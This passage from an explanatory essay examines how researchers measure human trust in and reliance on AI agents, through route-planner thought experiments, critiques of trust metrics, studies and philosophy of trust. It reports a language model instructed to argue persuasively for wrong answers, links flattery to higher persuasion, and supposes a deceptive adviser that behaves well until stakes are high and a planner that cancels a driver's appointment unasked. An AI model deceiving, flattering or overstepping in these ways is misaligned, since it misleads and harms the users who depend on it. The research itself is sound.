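Going from three tasks to 20 helps a fair amount, but after that, doubling the number of people helps much more than doubling the number of tasks. The card-game data show a similar pattern. Increasing the number of cards per person from five to 40 let the number of people fall from 400 to 200 without losing statistical power. With 200 people, going from 40 cards to 100 gained little. Baker and colleagues warn against using their figures to plan other studies, so a researcher needs a pilot to estimate *b* and *w*.

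A few tasks per person can be enough to compare groups. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* reports simulations of experiments on the McGurk effect, an illusion in which a speaker's lip movements change the sound that people hear. A study with two trials per person needed 150 people to detect a 20-point difference reliably, compared with 100 people at ten trials each. But two trials give only a coarse measure of any one person, since the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. The two-agent experiment needs more than two tasks per person because the researcher also wants to know whether each person matched, guessed or always chose the same agent.

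The number of different tasks matters for another reason. Suppose the traffic forecasts teach people that Agent B does badly near the football stadium, and three of the four test trips go past it. The forecasts will appear very helpful, and recruiting another thousand people would only make the researcher more confident in a result that depends on those trips. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), researchers seldom account for the fact that their materials are a sample, just as their participants are. Using a wide range of trips helps, as does letting the group effect in the model vary from trip to trip. The researcher would still need to test several pairs of planners to learn whether the forecasts help people choose between planners other than these two.

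### A ratio that measures agreement

Another way to put a number on trust is the ratio that Miller criticises for measuring agreement instead of reliance. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers reveals about another. They divide it by the average time people take to answer and call the result the information transfer rate, or ITR. Their trust score is:

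*T = ITR(person's answers, AI's answers) ÷ ITR(person's answers, correct answers)*

If both rates use the same average time, as the definition implies, time cancels out and the score depends only on the two amounts of information, although the paper says it also reflects how long people take.

When the two options are equally common and errors are equally likely on either, the information that one set of answers gives about another depends only on how often they match. If they match on a share *m* of questions, the information is 1 + *m* log₂ *m* + (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *m*) bits. The person who never looked at the AI scored 0.33 with the better AI because her answers matched the AI's on 74% of questions (0.17 bits) and the correct answers on 90% (0.53 bits).

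The ratio can indicate too much trust even when a person rejects every answer the AI gives. Suppose one person copies every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and another always gives the opposite answer. Each person's answers contain 1 bit of information about the AI's answers, which is the maximum, and 0.28 bits about the correct answers. Both people therefore get a ratio of 3.6, which is meant to indicate far too much trust.

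Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment shows how poorly the ratio measures reliance. They asked online workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and to sort books into nine categories. Some workers saw plain text, and others saw three highlighted words that one of two explanation methods had picked as important to an AI's prediction. The workers did not see the prediction or know that there was an AI. For film reviews, the ratio was 0.71 with plain text, 0.96 with one method and 1.22 with the other. Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that the group with the ratio of 1.22 trusted the AI too much.

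Those workers labelled 85% of the reviews correctly, compared with 78% for workers who saw plain text. The highlighting may well have led them to make some of the same mistakes as the AI, which would be worth knowing, but they could not have decided to rely on an AI they had never heard of. For book reviews, even the workers who saw plain text, and therefore nothing the AI produced, had a ratio of 0.95, close to the supposed ideal of 1.

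Newer measures avoid much of this by recording what people think before they see the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two. One is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it is right. The other is how often they keep their own when they were right and it is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move towards the AI's figure, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. Someone who first values a house at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £260,000 and settles on £230,000 has moved halfway.

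These measures suit studies of whether people can tell good advice from bad, but they exclude questions on which the person and the AI agree from the start. If a person is right on 60 of 100 two-option questions, the AI is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 56. Only the other 44 can show whether the person relies on the AI. In a two-agent test phase, the person would choose an agent before seeing any answers, so all 100 questions would count.

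## What a choice between two agents can and cannot show

Suppose a group of drivers gives Agent A 90% of its test trips without seeing either planner's routes. A researcher would like to conclude that the drivers' trust in Agent A was warranted, meaning that it fits Agent A's trustworthiness and results from it. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. With something at stake, the drivers gave Agent A far more trips than Agent B.
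2. People who do that trust Agent A.
3. Agent A is trustworthy.
4. Agent A's trustworthiness is what led the drivers to trust it.
5. Therefore, the drivers' trust in Agent A was warranted.

The experiment shows how many trips each planner got and that Agent A is better than Agent B. The other steps need further assumptions or measurements, and each step can fail.

### Trusted, or only distrusted less

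A choice between two agents ranks them, but it does not show whether the person trusts or distrusts either one. A driver who expects both planners to make her late on at least three trips out of four distrusts both, but she still has to pick one if the choice is forced.

The claim that Agent A is trustworthy has the same weakness. If the researcher replaced the planners with two that were on time for 30% and 10% of trips, someone who always chose the better one would have a perfect reliance score but would be late on 70% of her trips.

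Letting drivers turn down both planners helps somewhat, but people also refuse agents for reasons other than distrust. A more exact method is to add a benchmark. Suppose the drivers can also use a taxi firm that they know to be on time on 75% of trips, with the same cost, effort and bonus rule as the planners. The researcher asks each driver to choose between the two planners, and then between each planner and the taxi:

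| What the driver believes about A and B | A or B? | A or taxi? | B or taxi? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% on time | A | A | B | Trusts both |
| 80% and 60% on time | A | A | Taxi | Trusts A, distrusts B |
| 50% and 30% on time | A | Taxi | Taxi | Distrusts both |

The researcher can tell these drivers apart by their answers to the other two questions, but not the first. The researcher can also estimate how often a driver expects Agent A to be on time by varying the taxi's punctuality. If she prefers Agent A to a taxi that is on time for 75% of trips, but not to one that is on time for 85%, she probably expects Agent A's rate to be between the two. Many people prefer a known chance to an unknown one, so this method may make them look slightly less trusting than they are.

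Some studies don't need a benchmark. For example, a study of whether a traffic forecast helps people tell two planners apart only needs to measure how people rank them. But a researcher would be wrong to describe that ranking as trust in the higher-ranked planner.

### One adviser that is always wrong

A correct ranking of two agents also may not show how much people would rely on the worse one if they met it alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a single adviser and varied how often it was right.

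In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

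The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The adviser always argued against the student's answer to this question, and the adviser was right for roughly half of the students, regardless of its earlier record. The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students but never showed them the correct answers. In the third, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded students on the fifth question.

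| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident students, with feedback | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: confident students, no feedback | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Some unsure students would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues assume that a person with confidence *c* switches by chance with probability (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, so someone who is certain never switches and someone with no idea switches half the time. Average confidence on the fifth question of the first experiment was 21%, so about 40% of students would be expected to switch by chance. Of the students with the always-wrong adviser, 61% switched, which is significantly more than chance (p = 0.007), even though they had just seen it get all four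 previous questions wrong.

When these students were asked how likely they would be to follow their adviser's advice in a real situation, they gave the always-right adviser an average of 4.1 out of 7 and the always-wrong one 2.5. If they had been able to choose between the two, most would presumably have chosen the always-right adviser. Their reliance scores would then have been close to 1.0, and a researcher might have concluded that they were well protected against the bad adviser.

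The 61% comes from fewer than 40 students, and it measures persuasion rather than delegation. The students heard the adviser's arguments before answering, unlike participants in a two-agent test phase. The adviser was also trying to persuade them, which an ordinary assistant may not do. Students resisted it better when they felt confident. By the fourth question of the first experiment, on which students had been confident, the always-wrong adviser won only 35% of disagreements. In the third experiment, its rate of 21% was not clearly above the chance rate of about 3% (p = 0.067).

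People can learn to rely less on a bad adviser and still rely on it too much when they are unsure. A two-agent experiment could check for this by adding a few tasks in which participants choose between the worse agent and their own judgment.

### Whether trustworthiness caused the choice

A driver who trusts the better planner may still do so for the wrong reason, as Ruth did when she chose Agent A for its attractive map. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski, 2017) compared the effects of an agent's looks and its reliability.

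Nineteen people answered four sets of 15 general-knowledge questions, with 40 seconds for each question and a search engine on a second screen. They gained a point for each correct answer and lost one for each mistake. In each set, an animated adviser offered suggestions on six questions. A reliable adviser was right on five of the six (83%) and an unreliable one on three (50%). The adviser had either an attractive face and voice or neutral ones, and each person met all four combinations of reliability and attractiveness.

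People's trust ratings depended on the adviser's looks and voice but not detectably on its reliability (p = 0.469). They also rated the attractive advisers as more accurate, but actual accuracy had no significant effect on this rating (p = 0.231). This is surprising because participants learned immediately whether each answer they gave was right.

The design made reliability hard to notice, though. The reliable and unreliable advisers differed by only two suggestions out of six. Each participant also saw only two faces, one attractive and one neutral, each paired once with a reliable adviser and once with an unreliable one. The researchers told participants to treat each adviser as new, but anyone who remembered a face would have had a mixed record to judge. The attractive voices also sounded more human in a preliminary test, so some of the effect may have come from human-likeness rather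 than beauty.

What people did is harder to interpret. They accepted more correct suggestions from reliable advisers, but those advisers made five correct suggestions and the unreliable ones made only three. Someone who accepted everything would show the same pattern. Yuksel and colleagues point out that people did not accept significantly more correct suggestions from the reliable adviser with the neutral face than from the unreliable advisers, although it made more of them. With 19 people, that could easily be chance. The time people took is somewhat better evidence that an adviser's looks affected behaviour. They spent less time on questions when the adviser was attractive (p = 0.022), perhaps because they checked its suggestions less.

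To test whether trustworthiness is the cause, a researcher can repeat the swap that would distinguish Ruth from Owen, this time with whole groups of drivers. Suppose the Blue planner always has an attractive map and the Orange planner a plain one. For half of the drivers, Blue runs Agent A's software and Orange runs Agent B's. For the other half, the researcher swaps the software and changes nothing else. If Blue gets 90% of the trips when it is the better planner and 60% when it is the worse one, swapping the software changed its share by 30 percentage points.

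Those figures would fit a group in which 30% of people always choose the better planner (as Owen would after counting late arrivals), 60% always choose Blue and 10% always choose Orange. Other mixtures would fit too. As with updates, a researcher who ran only the first half could not separate good judgement from a preference for Blue. The method also works for other influences. In *Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent*, 253 people played a cooperative version of Tetris with an agent whose reputation and performance the researchers varied separately. Trust depended mainly on performance, although reputation had some influence on the trust that people reported.

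Changing only an agent's trustworthiness is harder than it sounds. Suppose Agent B's software takes two seconds longer to load, and drivers find this annoying. Swapping the software would then change their choices even if none of them had noticed a late arrival. The result would look like warranted trust, but the drivers would be responding to the loading time.

An adviser that argues for wrong answers differs from one that argues for right answers in more than accuracy. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models used less mathematics when defending a wrong answer and more often made remarks like "I get why you'd think that", so students might have distrusted the always-wrong adviser because of its manner. The third experiment has a good control for this, a group of students who got no feedback. They saw the same differences in manner, but their later reliance on the two advisers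 did not differ significantly (38% and 48%). Students who got feedback relied on the always-right adviser more, by 46 points, probably because they had learned which adviser was accurate.

Some other students saw only a statement that a particular answer was correct, without any conversation. When given feedback, they followed the always-right source on the fifth question 25% of the time and the always-wrong one 6% of the time. The statements had almost no manner for students to respond to, so the difference must have come from accuracy.

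The students' reliance on the always-right adviser also shows that warranted trust can lead to a bad result. They relied on it because of its record, and this led 67% of them to abandon a correct answer after the researchers changed its behaviour without warning. The same could happen to Owen if someone secretly swapped the planners after he stopped counting.

Manner may still matter when people know an agent's record. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. A record of four right answers out of four, rather than two out of four, raised the model's success on the final question from 55% to 90%. It raised the human advisers' success only from 45% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore gave humans less credit for an equally good record, possibly because the human advisers often explained correct answers badly. Across the experiments,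 the odds of persuading someone were about 2.5 times as high when a model's opening message included flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation, but it is a reason to give both agents in an experiment the same manner.

### Relying on something without trusting it

Many philosophers would deny that reliance shows trust, even if the experiment were perfect. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) argues that trusting someone means depending on their good will, whereas we can rely on people's habits, fear or self-interest without trusting them. If someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers who no longer trust the people around them may still have to buy food there, and may rely on the security guards to frighten off poisoners.

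Baier's best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's wording allows for breaches of trust less serious than betrayal, although many later philosophers have treated every breach as a betrayal.

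Suppose that, in a two-agent experiment, Kant's neighbours had to set their clocks by either Kant or a less punctual man, and would miss a coach if they got the time wrong. They would choose Kant because he was more punctual. On Baier's account, they still would not trust him, even with something at stake, because their choice had nothing to do with his good will.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley (2014) thinks that trust requires the other person to have a commitment. Her account doesn't require good will. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges how much she will eat. You may come to rely on her leftovers, but this isn't trust, because she never committed to feeding you.

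The same condition applies to distrust. If you stop counting on the leftovers and bring your own sandwich, you are not distrusting your colleague, because she had made no commitment. So not relying on something is different from distrusting it. If a driver in a two-agent experiment never uses Agent B, it would be a mistake on Hawley's account to report this as distrust, especially when the driver knows the planner only as "Orange" and nobody has promised her anything about it. If a company had advertised Agent B as punctual, she might distrust the company.

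An experimenter can reply that a narrower notion of trust is enough, such as Jacovi and colleagues' trust in a machine to uphold a contract. The contract plays part of the role that commitment plays in Hawley's account, but it doesn't require anyone to have made a promise. This notion fits the practical question of whether a driver relies on the route planner that will get her to work on time. Route planners have no good will, and a driver can answer the question without supposing that they do.

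This seems right for route planners, as long as the researcher doesn't then return to the richer meaning and write as if people would feel betrayed or had judged an agent's character. Calling the result "warranted reliance" would avoid the argument, but it would leave out the belief and the accepted vulnerability that Miller and Jacovi's team want to include.

The philosophers' distinction matters more when an agent may have been built to mislead. An adviser that makes honest mistakes and one that follows instructions to deceive can have identical records, but the deceptive one may behave well until the stakes are high. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had the always-wrong adviser gave similar ratings to the likelihood that its errors were accidental (5.7 out of 7) and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). They knew that the adviser was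 unreliable but not why. A reliance score would not show this uncertainty, because either explanation is a good reason to choose a different adviser.

Baier also describes trust as letting someone look after a particular thing, with some freedom to decide how. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well, because nobody entrusted her with the decoration. An AI agent can overstep in the same way. If a route planner cancelled a driver's dentist appointment to get her to work on time, the trip would still count as a success in an experiment that scored only arrival times.

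### When ratings and behaviour disagree

If a choice doesn't prove trust, asking people directly may not settle the question either, because their answers often don't match what they do. In Kulms and Kopp's *More human-likeness, more trust?* (2019), people cooperated on a task with an agent presented as a computer, a virtual character or a human. They gave the more human-like agents higher trust ratings, but human-likeness did not affect whether they took the agent's advice. That depended only on how good the advice was.

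A human-like appearance raised people's ratings of trust but made no apparent difference to their behaviour. The behaviour was clearly the better guide to whether people will use good advice. This suggests that attractive faces may affect choices less than they affected ratings in *Brains or Beauty*.

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) found a different kind of mismatch. They asked 112 people to guess from short profiles whether each person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants gave a first answer, stated their confidence in it, saw an AI model's prediction and then gave a final answer. After each of the 16 main profiles, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction for that person. Some groups also saw the model's confidence or an explanation of its prediction.

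On profiles chosen to make people feel confident, participants rated their reliance on the model 7.8% lower than on difficult profiles, but their trust in it 5% higher. This makes sense if they often agreed with the model. Someone who is already sure that a surgeon in her fifties earns over $100,000 will trust a matching prediction without needing to rely on it. When participants switched to the model's answer, they rated their reliance 33.11% higher than when they kept their own answer, but their trust only 5.51% higher.

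Agreement was also a poor sign of reliance. In 29% of the cases where a participant and the model agreed, the participant rated her reliance below 3 out of 7. Counting agreement as reliance would have misclassified many of these cases, which supports Miller's argument for hiding the agent's answer.

However, both of these ratings are self-reports, and switching was the only behaviour measured. The study therefore shows that people distinguish relying on a prediction from trusting it, and that their reports of reliance match their behaviour more closely than their reports of trust do. Participants also rated their trust in one prediction at a time. A driver who chooses a planner for tomorrow has no prediction to judge, so her trust in the planner might match her behaviour more closely.

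Ratings sometimes show a difference that behaviour does not. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which students got no feedback, the always-right and always-wrong advisers were almost equally persuasive on the fifth question, at 90% and 89%. But students rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often, at 3.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0 for the always-wrong adviser. They seem to have noticed something about its accuracy that did not affect what they did, and a researcher who measured only behaviour would have missed this.

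The right measure depends on the question. Researchers should count choices if they want to learn whether an explanation leads people to hand tasks to the better agent, because people benefit from that agent only if they use it. Choices don't show whether people think an agent is honest, why they prefer it, or whether they use it only because they have no alternative, so researchers have to ask people directly. Papantonis and Belle recommend using trust scales alongside measures of reliance, or stating the hypothesis in terms of reliance from the start.

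Ratings can also supply some of the absolute information that a ranking lacks, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has no fixed meaning. One driver may give a 5 to a planner she expects to be on time for 90% of trips, while another may give it to a planner she expects to be on time for 60%. A better question for this purpose is how many of the next 20 trips each planner will complete on time, because the researcher can compare the answers with the planners' results.
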